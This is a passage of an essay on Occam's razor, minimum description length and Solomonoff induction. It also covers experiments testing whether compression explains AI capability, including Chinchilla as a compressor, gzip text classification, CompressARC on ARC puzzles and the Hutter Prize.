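Here P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(E|h) is the probability of the examples if the hypothesis is true. Minimising the sum means maximising P(h) × P(E|h), so the rule picks the hypothesis that is most probable given the examples. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to state has a prior probability of about one in a million. Choosing a code for hypotheses therefore means choosing a prior, and without a code, the advice to prefer short hypotheses doesn't specify which ones to prefer.

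### The Occam theorem

In 1987 Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved a theorem that looks like a justification of the razor. Imagine a learner who sees mushrooms picked at random, each with a label that says whether it is edible. She has a list of |H| hypotheses, drawn up before she saw any mushrooms, and chooses one that fits all m examples. If

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)),

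then with probability at least 1 − δ her hypothesis is wrong about at most a fraction ε of new mushrooms from the same source.

A hypothesis that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of mushrooms fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The list contains at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them fits all m examples is below |H|e^(−εm). The condition on m makes this bound at most δ.

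There are about a million descriptions of 20 bits. For a learner who considers all of them, 185 examples are enough to be 99% sure of an error rate of at most 10%. Length matters here only because there are few short strings. If her list instead contained a million hypotheses that each filled a whole disk, 185 examples would still be enough, as long as she fixed the list in advance. But suppose she sees the mushrooms first and then invents a language in which the letter Q means "exactly the mushrooms labelled edible so far are edible". This hypothesis is one letter long and fits every example, but the theorem does not apply to it because she chose the language after seeing the labels.

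Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a version in which hypotheses have different prior weights P(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, after n examples,

true error ≤ observed error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If a description of K bits gets a weight of 2^−K, then with 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, a 100-bit hypothesis does at most 6 percentage points worse on new examples than on old ones. For a 1,000-bit hypothesis, the limit is 19 points. But the bound is equally valid for any other weights fixed in advance, including ones that give half the total weight to a single enormous table. The looser bound for long hypotheses also doesn't show that they predict badly.

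Both theorems also assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, which is exactly what someone who doubts that the future will resemble the past would question.

### Does Solomonoff's theory justify the razor?

Simple hypotheses are easier to work with, so as practical advice Occam's razor hardly needs defending. The claim that simpler hypotheses lead us to the truth does. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs an argument for it that he finds in many writings on Solomonoff induction:

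1. Solomonoff's predictors favour continuations that make the whole sequence more compressible.
2. These predictors converge on the true probabilities in essentially every case, meaning whenever the source is computable.
3. So predictors that favour simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

Sterkenburg rejects the argument because of a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2013. One can define Solomonoff's predictors by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine, which makes them appear to favor short programs. One can also define them as averages over all semi-computable sources, with any semi-computable weights. The theorem shows that the two definitions give the same predictors.

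The argument's first premise then becomes that these predictors assume a semi-computable source, and its second that they are reliable if the source is semi-computable. It follows only that they are reliable when their assumption is true. "We got out what we put in, after all," Sterkenburg writes. Any mixture is reliable when its own assumption is true, whether the methods in it are long or short.

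One might answer that the weights themselves favor simple hypotheses. *Dissolving the Problem of Induction*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a counting argument for this. The weights of all hypotheses add to 1, so at most a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of one in a thousand or more. There are infinitely many complicated hypotheses and only a limited number of simple ones, so nearly all the complicated ones must have tiny weights.

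The counting argument is correct, but it supports only a very weak version of Occam's razor. A prior that gives 99% of its weight to programs longer than a million bits also satisfies this version, as long as the weights eventually shrink. The argument therefore doesn't help a scientist choose among the handful of hypotheses they actually compare.

Sterkenburg suggested in 2016 that it might be better to treat computability as a limit on our methods than as an assumption about the world. In his 2026 chapter, he argues that this fails too, because of Putnam's argument.

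### Green, grue and the choice of machine

The LessWrong post claims that science finds compressed models of the world, so the problem of induction reduces to the problem of justifying Occam's razor. A commenter replied that we then have to ask which language the description should be short in, and mentioned "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s.

An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before 2030 (the date is our choice), or blue and not examined before then. It is bleen if the colours are swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. In English, "all emeralds are green" is short, while "all emeralds are grue" needs an extra clause with a date. If that clause takes 20 bits, the odds are about a million to one in favour of green. But in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", green needs the extra clause, because a green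 emerald is grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. The odds then favour grue by the same amount. Two people who apply MDL to the same emeralds in these two languages will therefore disagree about whether emeralds first examined from 2030 onwards will be green or blue. Examining another million green emeralds before then will not change the odds in either language.

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity reply that the choice of language can change the length of a description by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates from one reference machine to the other. In the example, both reasoners will agree once someone examines emeralds after 2030.

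According to Sterkenburg, the force of this reply depends on whether one fixes the machines or the record first. For any two fixed machines, their difference *per symbol* shrinks to zero as the record grows. But if the record is fixed first, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes, because some machine prints that record in response to a single bit. Solomonoff long thought this dependence on the choice of machine was a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but he came to accept the choice as a form of prior information. Carnap had similarly moved from a single measure of how far evidence supports a hypothesis to a continuum of them.

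How much the constant matters depends on how well the data distinguish the hypotheses. In the earlier example of two theories whose errors differ by 5%, the better theory saves 0.07 bits per observation, so it makes up for a description 300 bits longer after about 4,300 observations. Many sciences can collect that much data. But if two hypotheses agree on everything observed so far, more data of the same kind can't make up for a difference of even one bit. People need Occam's razor most in these cases, and knowing that the constant is bounded doesn't help them choose.

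### Compression in place of falsification

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to avoid the problem of induction by denying that science uses induction. On his account, scientists propose hypotheses and discard the ones that observation refutes, without inferring that the future will resemble the past. Thornton (2011), in *Is there any Need to Mention Induction?*, thinks Popper was right to try to do without induction, but finds elimination implausible as the mechanism because there are too many hypotheses to eliminate and scientists don't work that way. He proposes that agents only look for more efficient representations of what they have already seen, and that successful predictions are a side effect.

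Thornton's example has five swans, each described by its size, colour, behaviour and type. Each attribute has four possible values, so the list contains 20 symbols of 2 bits each. All five are white, but they vary in size, and some are flying while others are swimming. He replaces each description with one new symbol, which stands for "medium, large or small; white; flying or swimming; swan". This loses 12.9 of the 40 bits but leaves only nine symbols, five for the swans and four for the definition, so the average information per symbol rises from 2 bits to 3.01. A definition that covers only four of the swans, with the medium-sized one's description left unchanged, gives an average of 2.67 bits. The best representation therefore implies that all swans are white, and it allows for a medium-sized white swan in flight, which was not on the list.

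Thornton acknowledges that such predictions succeed only if the world is uniform. So he still needs the assumption that Popper wanted to do without, though he uses it to explain why the method works rather than as part of the method. Thornton also thinks he escapes the objection that no method can succeed in every possible world, because his method doesn't apply to random data, which can't be compressed. But a record of five white swans can be compressed whatever colour the sixth is. The choice of attributes also determines in advance what counts as similar. If the list recorded "white if seen before 2030, otherwise black" as a single value, the same procedure would predict black swans from 2030 onwards.

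*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (Burfoot, 2011) uses compression to test theories. It imagines a physicist, Sophie, who predicts that a ball will land after 2 seconds, and a self-styled shaman in her class who predicts between 1 and 30 seconds. The ball lands after 2.134 seconds, and the shaman claims victory because his range includes the result. Sophie replies that her prediction is the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and that they should compare the probabilities they each gave to the actual result. If the clock records milliseconds and the shaman spreads his probability evenly over his range, encoding the result takes 14.8 bits with his forecast and 9.7 with hers.

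Later, an explosion kills Sophie's collaborator and destroys the only apparatus for studying a new quantum phenomenon. She has plenty of data but cannot get any more, so she tests her theory by turning it into a compressor, which reduces the data from 870 billion bits to 3.3 billion. A rival then compresses the same data to 2.1 billion bits, using a theory with many parameters fitted to the data. But his program takes up 6.7 billion bits, which brings his total to 8.8 billion, while Sophie's program adds a negligible amount to hers.

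Burfoot derives a method from this story for any science with a large database. Researchers write each new theory as a compressor and add the compressor's length to the length of the compressed data. If the total is lower than that of the current best theory, the new theory replaces it. He regards this as a graded version of Popper's demand that theories make risky predictions. A theory can encode some outcomes in fewer bits only by using more bits for others, so a bad theory makes the file longer. Newtonian physics, which is false in detail but very accurate, still gets an excellent score.

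The reference machine hardly matters in Sophie's case, because her advantage is 5.5 billion bits and a translator between two programming languages is far shorter than that. The choice of database matters more, because many unimportant bits, such as those in cat videos, could outweigh a few important ones. Burfoot treats compression as a substitute for predictive tests. He writes that the real goal is to evaluate a theory's predictive power, and Sophie still hopes that somebody will rebuild the apparatus.

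### No free lunch

Burfoot also stresses that mathematics alone can't produce a good compressor. No lossless code can average fewer than N bits over all strings of N bits. The PNG format makes photographs 40–50% smaller only because their neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and it makes most other strings longer.

Machine learning has similar results, known as no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a learner must guess yes-or-no labels for two objects she hasn't seen. There are four possible labellings, and if all are equally likely, every guess gets one label right on average. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that, in general, every learner gets half of the unseen labels right when averaged over all possible labellings, so a preference for short hypotheses does no better than a preference for long ones.

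Goldblum and his co-authors reply that an average over all labellings is almost entirely an average over incompressible ones. They prove their own version of the theorem to make the connection explicit. If n yes-or-no labels come from coin tosses, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p has an average log loss of at least

1 − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)/n

bits per label, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier and c is a constant. A classifier of 10,000 bits can therefore save only about a hundredth of a bit per label on a million random labels. To save more, it would have to contain the labels.

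The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of several tables of real data and of two standard collections of small photographs. In most cases the compressed labels, the network's parameters and the decompression program together took up far fewer bits than a plain list of the labels, so these labels are very unlikely to be random. The researchers also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The bounds they computed from the compressed size of these networks accounted for most of the networks' accuracy on new cases, although the tables had no spatial structure.

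The no-free-lunch theorems don't show that a preference for short hypotheses is useless in our world. But the evidence against applying them to our world is empirical, and it concerns data that people have chosen to collect. Low Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't guarantee that data can be learned, as the output of pseudorandom generators shows.

### The weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest

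*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) argues that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalising well. It recommends choosing the *weakest* hypothesis that fits, meaning the one compatible with the largest number of possible statements. A long sentence can assert nothing, while the short sentence "All things are blue crabs" is very strong because it rules out nearly everything.

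In one of his examples, statements are sets of letters, and the hypotheses {z} and {j, k} both pick out the right answers in the known cases. Selecting for short description leads to {z}, which has fewer letters. Selecting for weakness leads to {j, k}, because four of the six full statements in the example contain both j and k, while only two contain z.

Bennett proves that choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises the probability of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. In his formalism, each additional statement that a hypothesis allows doubles the number of tasks to which it generalises. This wouldn't vindicate Sophie's shaman, because weakness counts only among hypotheses that single out the correct answers in the known cases.

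He tested both rules on binary addition and multiplication. Each correct string had four bits of input and four of output, so each operation had 16 correct strings. He gave a program some of these strings, and it constructed the weakest and the shortest formulas of propositional logic that fit them. It then deleted one bit from every string and used each formula to restore the missing bit. A formula counted as generalising only if it recovered exactly the 16 correct strings. He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each setting.

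| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest formula generalised | Shortest formula generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

With six examples of addition, the difference between the weakest and the shortest formulas was well within the margin of error. With 14 examples, the weakest formula did more than twice as well as the shortest for both addition and multiplication. The gap is smaller when partial success counts. After 14 examples of multiplication, the weakest formulas recovered 96% of the correct strings on average, and the shortest recovered 93%.

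The theorem assumes that tasks are sampled uniformly from all possible tasks. Goldblum and colleagues criticise this kind of assumption because real tasks are not distributed that way. Bennett grants that another rule may do better on particular tasks. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) repeats the claim that no rule needs fewer examples than weakness, again for a uniform distribution. The experiment is better evidence because arithmetic is a real task, but it tests shortness in only one language, with only the connectives "and", "or" and "not". In a language with a word for addition, the shortest hypothesis would presumably be "the output is the sum of the inputs", which is right in all 16 cases. Bennett has shown that the shortest hypothesis can be a poor choice when the language doesn't suit the task. This is a problem for MDL, but weakness also depends on the choice of vocabulary.

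### The preferences of neural networks

A neural network has no explicit rule for choosing hypotheses, but it may still be biased towards some of them. One can find out which by setting the network's parameters at random and seeing which function it computes. A yes-or-no function of seven yes-or-no inputs is a table of 128 answers, so there are 2^128 such functions. If random parameters were equally likely to produce any of them, the function that always answers "no" would almost never appear.

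Chris Mingard and three colleagues report an experiment of this kind in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), which Sterkenburg describes in his 2026 chapter. The researchers sampled the parameters of a fully connected network and recorded how often each function appeared. The frequencies roughly followed 2^−K, where K is an estimate of the function's complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods that includes gzip. Different ways of sampling the parameters gave much the same result. The researchers suggest that if real data are simple in the same sense, this bias would help explain why networks generalise so well.

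Goldblum and his co-authors found a similar preference in language models. They generated number sequences from a small language of arithmetic expressions, which let them measure each sequence's complexity exactly. GPT-3 gave simple sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and its larger versions had a stronger preference. Randomly initialised models, which had not been trained, also preferred simple sequences, so some of the bias must come from the design of the network.

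Mingard's team see a qualitative similarity between their networks and Solomonoff induction, since both allow every hypothesis and exponentially favour the simple ones. Sterkenburg finds the experiment interesting but doubts that the comparison explains anything, because every predictor corresponds to some code and so favours whatever is short in that code. Saying that a network has a simplicity bias is therefore informative only if one also specifies the code and the data it suits.

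The experiment answers the question about the code, at least roughly. The researchers didn't design Lempel–Ziv compression to match their network, so the result does more than restate that every learner has some bias. But Lempel–Ziv complexity is a poor stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity on some simple data. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of π, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor can't shorten them. A random network would presumably almost never compute a function whose table of 128 answers was copied from those digits.

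## Experiments and measurements on AI systems

A bias towards simple functions may help neural networks generalise, but that doesn't show that compression makes an AI system capable. Some researchers have tested for a link by using language models to compress files, or compressors to sort texts and solve puzzles. Others have compared how well models compress text with how well they answer test questions. Arithmetic coding turns any good predictor into a good compressor, so we should expect capable models to compress well, and we learn more from results that this doesn't guarantee.

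### Text models that compress pictures and speech

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues used the language model Chinchilla with arithmetic coding to compress three one-gigabyte files: an extract from English Wikipedia, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recordings of people reading books aloud. Chinchilla had been trained on text, and the researchers thought its training data was unlikely to include images or audio. They compared it with gzip, the image format PNG and the lossless audio format FLAC. They also trained a small network on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. The table shows how many megabytes remained of every 1,000 after compression.

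| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 323 | 707 | 364 | negligible |
| PNG | 429 | 585 | 322 | negligible |
| FLAC | 895 | 619 | 309 | negligible |
| Small network | 170 | 2,158 | 2,282 | 6 |
| Chinchilla | 83 | 480 | 210 | 140,000 |

Chinchilla compressed photographs more than PNG did and speech more than FLAC did, if the model's own size isn't counted. The abstract gives even smaller compressed sizes for Chinchilla, 434 megabytes for photographs and 164 for speech. Its Wikipedia result is harder to interpret because its training data included Wikipedia, and it may have memorized some of the articles. It can't have memorized the photographs, so they are better evidence of a general ability.

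That ability seems to require a large model. A version of Chinchilla with one billion parameters compressed photographs less than PNG did, and one with seven billion compressed them more. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech. Delétang and his co-authors think the large models succeed by adapting to their input. The compression rate improved over the course of each 2,048-byte piece, although the model's weights never changed.

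The experiment adds to the theorem by showing that a model trained to predict text can also predict pictures and sound, as one would hope if prediction is a general skill. But Chinchilla learned to do this by lowering its log loss, and the experiment gives no evidence that it searched for short descriptions in any further sense.

Chinchilla does worse than ordinary compressors once its own size is counted. Its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the compressed version of a one-gigabyte Wikipedia file is 140 times as large as the original. LZMA2, the best of the ordinary compressors on text, reduces the same file to 230 megabytes. Excluding the model's size, Chinchilla saves another 147 megabytes per gigabyte, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text to offset the size of its parameters.

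Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues looked for models small enough to save more space on a single gigabyte of data than their weights take up. They trained networks of at most 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, pictures, sound or mixtures of these, then tested them on data from other sources. With the weights included, their best network reduced a gigabyte of speech to 487 megabytes, against 538 for FLAC. It reduced photographs to 285, against 426 for PNG, and text to 217, against 286 for LZMA2. According to the abstract, it also beat JPEG-XL, a newer picture format, but in the full results JPEG-XL does better, reducing the photographs to 260 megabytes.

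When these small networks were trained on one kind of data, they failed to beat the standard compressors on another kind. Mixing in other data during training didn't help. A network trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and another 82.5 gigabytes of pictures or sound. The networks were also slow. The best one for text took more than five days to compress a gigabyte, while gzip took less than two minutes.

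Fabrice Bellard, a programmer, compresses text with a neural network without sending its weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and train it on the file as they go, always predicting the next piece before learning from it, so both end up with the same weights. His network has up to 187 million parameters, which would fill 374 megabytes, yet it compressed the gigabyte of text to 204 megabytes. This is an example of the sequential form of MDL. It shows that a network can be larger than the compressed file and still provide a short description of the data, as long as the receiver has enough computing power to repeat the training.

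Researchers have also tried compressing text before a model learns from it. Most language models do this mildly, by replacing common strings of letters with single symbols called tokens. Delétang and his co-authors found that a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens helped a network with 200,000 parameters compress Wikipedia to 19.3% of its size instead of 22.9%. But a network with 38 million parameters did worse with the tokens, compressing it to 9.0% instead of 6.4%. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues mention a more extreme case from 2024, in which Brian Lester and others trained language models on text that a strong neural compressor had already shortened, and the training could fail completely.

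A good compressor removes the regularities that a learner could pick up, so its output looks much like random data. An agent that kept its memories in the shortest possible form might save space but find it harder to learn anything new from them.

### Sorting texts with gzip

If compression is the core of intelligence, an ordinary compressor should be able to do some tasks that seem to need understanding. In *Less is More*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2022) used gzip to sort texts by topic. They joined two texts and measured how many bytes gzip saved by compressing them together, much as Sutskever later imagined doing with his files X and Y. A news report about a tiny flying robot adds fewer bytes to another report about a flying robot than to one about the swimmer Michael Phelps, because gzip can refer back to strings that the two robot reports share.

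Write C(x) for the compressed length of a text x, and C(xy) for the compressed length of x and y joined together. The distance between the texts is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y)).

If text x compresses to 200 bytes, text y to 220, and the two together to 300, the distance between them is 100/220, or 0.45. If they have nothing in common and take 420 bytes together, the distance is 1. To classify a new text, the program finds the closest labelled texts and copies their label.

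The method has no parameters, needs no training and takes about fifteen lines of code. On one collection of news reports it was 93.7% accurate, close to the 94.4% of BERT, a neural network with 109 million parameters. It also appeared to beat BERT on five collections unlike anything in BERT's training data, including news in Swahili and Kinyarwanda. The paper attracted thousands of readers on social media after it was published at a conference in 2023.

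The scores later turned out to be too high. The program looked at the two nearest texts, which often had different labels, and Sinai (2023) explains in *gzip knn* that the code chose between the labels in the same loop that checked the answers. If one neighbour was about sport and the other about politics, the program scored a point if either label was correct. Sinai credits the programmer Ken Schutte with noticing the problem. In a reply on bazingagin, the team described their figure as an upper bound, which assumes that the program guesses correctly at every tie, and pointed out that an appendix had mentioned this.

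Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated gzip's scores as if it broke ties at random. Its average accuracy over seven collections fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, compared with 88.1% for BERT. Gzip now did worse than BERT on news in Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Kirundi. Opitz left a Filipino collection out of the average because its test texts seemed to be the same as its training texts.

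He also replaced gzip with a much simpler distance, the number of words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. When it ignored words of three letters or fewer, this method scored 74.4% and ran many times faster than gzip. A simple classifier that learns a weight for each word scored 87.8%, almost as high as BERT.

Gzip can sort texts by topic, apparently because texts on the same topic repeat the same words. Opitz remarks that reducing a text to its set of words is a kind of lossy compression. If so, a lossy method that discards word order did slightly better at this task than gzip, which preserves every letter.

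A compressor that shrinks files more doesn't necessarily give a better measure of distance for classifying them. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) warn in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* that language models compress text well but give unpredictable results when used to measure distance, probably because two unrelated texts joined together are unlike anything in the models' training data. In the paper's tests, compression-based methods were about as good as conventional ones on most data and much better at recognising malicious software.

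### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

CompressARC is a more direct test because it searches for a short description and takes its answer from the description it finds. Liao and Gu (*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, 2025) designed it for ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to one more grid. AI systems usually train on huge amounts of data before attempting these puzzles, but CompressARC starts from scratch on each puzzle and uses no other data.

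Liao and Gu imagine a program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing grid, which it may fill in however it likes. They look for a short program of this kind as follows:

1. The program draws random numbers, and a small neural network turns them into probabilities for the colour of every cell in every grid.
2. To reproduce the puzzle exactly, the program needs some bits to select suitable random numbers, and further bits to correct the colours that the network leaves in doubt.
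3. A formula estimates both costs. The bits for selecting the random numbers are a KL divergence, and the bits for the corrections are the log loss on the known cells. The missing grid costs nothing.
4. Over 2,000 steps, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights and the choice of random numbers to make the sum smaller.
5. CompressARC then reads the missing grid from the network's output and submits two guesses.

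The program "print 01 fifty times" reproduces a record without predicting what comes next. Liao and Gu avoid this problem by leaving the missing grid open, so the program has to print some grid there as well as the known ones. They rely on Occam's razor to argue that a short description of the examples should fill the gap as the rule requires.

In one puzzle, a grid contains boxes whose colours depend on their position, with red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left. After 50 steps, CompressARC had put the lines between the boxes in the right places but gave the other cells much the same average colour. By step 350 it had matched the colours to the directions, and its answer barely improved after step 1,500. The random numbers came in 18 blocks, and by the end 14 of them carried no information. The other four recorded the positions of the lines and the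 colour for each direction, so the short description contained the rule. But in some repeats, the search for a shorter description also removed the information from one of these four blocks, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the answer.

CompressARC solved 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. A standard image network trained on the same examples solved 0.75%. CompressARC's score is impressive for a network with 76,000 parameters and no other data, but it is far below those of the best systems. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in 2024, and a search through a list of possible rules, with no neural network, had already reached 40%. These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

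It is hard to say how much of the 20% is due to compression. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand for this kind of puzzle, using the benchmark's training puzzles as a guide. The network treats all colours alike, treats a rotated or reflected puzzle like the original, and has built-in operations for shifting things by one cell and extending them in a line. The image network that scored 0.75% lacked both this design and the goal of a short description, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

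The sum that CompressARC minimises also leaves out the network's weights, which are different for every puzzle. At 16 bits each, 76,000 weights take about 1.2 million bits, as many as about 400 grids of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The omission can be defended because the weights take the same number of bits whatever their values, so they don't affect which solution has the smallest sum. But with the weights included, the full program is much longer than a plain list of the puzzle's colours. CompressARC therefore tests pressure to keep only part of a description short, in a network that already suits the puzzles, and the pressure seems to work under those conditions.

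### Compression rates and test scores

Some researchers compare existing models instead of adding compression to a system and measuring the effect. The best-known comparison is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024), which Qin and Zhang cite in *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026). It found a nearly linear relation between how well language models compress text and how they score on benchmarks. For example, if saving a tenth of a bit per letter goes with five more points on a test, saving another tenth goes with about five more.

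This correlation is useful for choosing between such models, because log loss on a text they haven't seen is easy to measure and requires no questions or marking. But it doesn't show that compressing better *causes* a model to answer better. More data and larger networks lower log loss and also raise scores, so compression and scores could improve together even if neither depended on the other. More plausibly, they depend on many of the same abilities, an explanation that requires only good prediction. For example, a model that knows the capital of Peru will both answer a question about it and predict the word "Lima" in a travel guide.

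Changing how models are trained can show how closely their log loss and test scores are connected. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) varied how much preceding text models could use during training to predict the next token. They trained models of four sizes, up to 750 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of books. Log loss on ordinary text was lowest when the models trained with about 8,192 tokens in view, but scores on tests of language and general knowledge were highest at about 2,048. Increasing the length from about 2,048 to about 8,192 tokens therefore improved prediction but lowered test scores.

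Uzunoglu and his co-authors suggest that a model with plenty of relevant text in its input needs to store less knowledge in its weights. They also think the test questions may favour shorter lengths because the questions are short themselves. Whatever the cause, compression and test scores can diverge even among models that differ in only one respect. This makes a compression score a poor guide to small differences between models. It doesn't overturn the general correlation, because the models were small and the effect is modest compared with the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

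Reinforcement learning, which developers now commonly use to train language models further, raises a larger doubt. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever people wrote, including their mistakes, while reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that pass some check, such as a correct solution to a mathematical problem. A model could therefore get better at mathematics while giving lower probabilities to ordinary prose, and so compress that prose less well. A correlation among models that learned mainly by predicting text does not rule this out.

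### Measuring an agent's tools in bits

Besides running a model, today's AI systems often search for documents, run programs and check their own work. Qin and Zhang extend the idea of code length to such systems by counting the bits that a system still needs, on average, to reproduce a target it has not seen. They measure a tool's value by how much it reduces that number.

They tried this in several small experiments:

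- **Reversed text.** A small language model needed 2.88 bits per byte to encode Wikipedia text with every line written backwards. With a tool that turned the lines round again, it needed 0.74.
- **Chess.** Encoding the moves of 100 games took 9.83 bits per move when a model treated them as ordinary text. Ruling out illegal moves reduced this to 6.55.
- **Questions.** The answers to 100 questions took 24.5 bits each without any documents and 6.2 with relevant ones. Irrelevant documents saved three bits on average but made the code longer for 24 of the questions.

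Code length can measure progress that success rates don't show. If a tool raises the probability of the right output from 2^−100 to 2^−10, it shortens the code for that output by 90 bits, but a hundred runs of the system would probably all fail with or without the tool. Code length also measures the benefit of extra computing. In one experiment, a system had to send a summary of a short story from which a model could rebuild the main events. Trying 64 summaries for each story instead of one reduced the average message from 292 bits to 128, but most of the reduction came from the first few attempts.

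In other cases, the code length adds little information beyond the success rate. One task was to produce a protein sequence that a checking program would accept as belonging to the right family. When the system could read why a candidate had failed and repair it, its success rate rose from 68% to 98% and the average code length fell from 403 bits to 28. A success takes only a few bits, but a failure takes more than a thousand because the system must then spell out the original sequence. Nearly all of the reduction in code length therefore comes from having fewer failures.

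Qin and Zhang acknowledge that the experiments are small and that the figures don't carry over to deployed systems. The measure leaves out the size of the tools and documents, on the assumption that both sides already have them, just as Chinchilla's 83 megabytes don't include its weights. The reversing tool saves bits only because the model predicts reversed text so badly. A text and its reverse contain the same information, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would save almost nothing by reversing it.

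The work starts from the slogan that compression is intelligence, but the results can't confirm it, because any tool that makes the desired output more probable shortens the code by definition. Code length is a convenient measure of how much a tool helps, and it works equally well for someone who thinks intelligence has nothing to do with compression.

### The Hutter Prize

In 1999 the computer scientist Matthew Mahoney proposed compression as a test of AI. In Hurwitz and colleagues' summary of his argument, a program can't predict the next letter of a sentence accurately unless it understands the text, and predicting letters is equivalent to compressing them. The size of the compressed file can then serve as a test score, without anyone having to judge the result. Mahoney tested the compressors of his day and was comforted to find that compression, "like AI, is still unsolved".

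In 2006 Marcus Hutter started the Hutter Prize, a compression competition, hoping to motivate researchers to build intelligent systems. It rewards people who compress a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia, the same file that Delétang and colleagues used, into less space than anyone before them. The size of the decompressor counts towards the total, so entrants gain nothing by storing the text in the program. According to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, entrants may use roughly one processor core, less than 10 gigabytes of memory and less than 100 gigabytes of disk space.

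The leading entry is a variant of CMIX, which combines the predictions of many neural networks. Mahoney also runs the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a contest that uses the same file but allows more computing. Hurwitz and colleagues report that in September 2026 its top entry, another descendant of CMIX, reduced the one-gigabyte file to about 97 megabytes, including the program.

Chinchilla compressed this file to 83 megabytes, not counting its weights, which is only 14 megabytes less than the contest entry's 97. The entry's total includes its program, which can hardly contain all that Chinchilla learned about medicine or programming. The gap is small partly because Chinchilla saw only 2,048 bytes at a time, while the contest entry could use everything earlier in the file. But the comparison also shows that compressing a single gigabyte of text draws on little of a large model's knowledge.

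Gwern praises the prize's rules as theoretically elegant but argues that they exclude modern AI. If one model were a terabyte larger than another and saved a hundredth of a bit more on every byte, it would have to compress 800 terabytes of text before the saving made up for its extra size. On one gigabyte it would lose, and the rules would rank a model like GPT-5 as "stupider than a cat". Gwern also finds that after 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, except that researchers use its files as a convenient test.

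The essay proposes replacing the penalty for size with a test on text that hasn't been written yet, so that models can't have memorised it. Entrants would submit their models, and the organisers would run them, with a fixed amount of computing, on the changes people made to Wikipedia over the following month or year. Entrants would also receive the current champion's forecasts and would score only by improving on them. If the champion gave an edit a probability of 1/8 and a new model gave it 1/4, the new model would gain one bit.

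This seems a better way to rank large models, but a good score would no longer prove that somebody has found a short description of the whole file, as it does under the original rules. The proposed rules allow a model of any length, provided that it runs within the computing limit. The competition would rank models by how well they predict and use compression only as the unit of the score.

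## Whether compressing well amounts to understanding

The winner of a competition like the one Gwern proposes would predict text better than any rival, but it might not understand the text. If comprehension is compression, as Chaitin claims, a program that predicts this well should also understand, at least if it is short. Philosophers have turned his slogan into a definition and looked for counterexamples. One group of researchers has tested whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has also learned the law that governs it.

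### The identity claim

Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, traces the idea that compression amounts to understanding to Leibniz, who pointed out in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points. Hermann Weyl concluded in 1932 that if a law may be as complex as we like, every set of facts obeys a law, and saying so tells us nothing. Chaitin therefore measures the size of a theory in bits. Any set of facts has a theory as long as the facts themselves, which prints them "as is", but he doesn't count that as a theory worth having. For him, a theory succeeds to the extent that it is much shorter than the facts. He grants that people understood things before computers existed, but says they couldn't measure how well.

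In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) defines one person as understanding something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can produce more information about it that is useful in that context from a shorter, accurate representation. He measures length by minimum description length (MDL). His account concerns human minds, but *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends it to AI systems.

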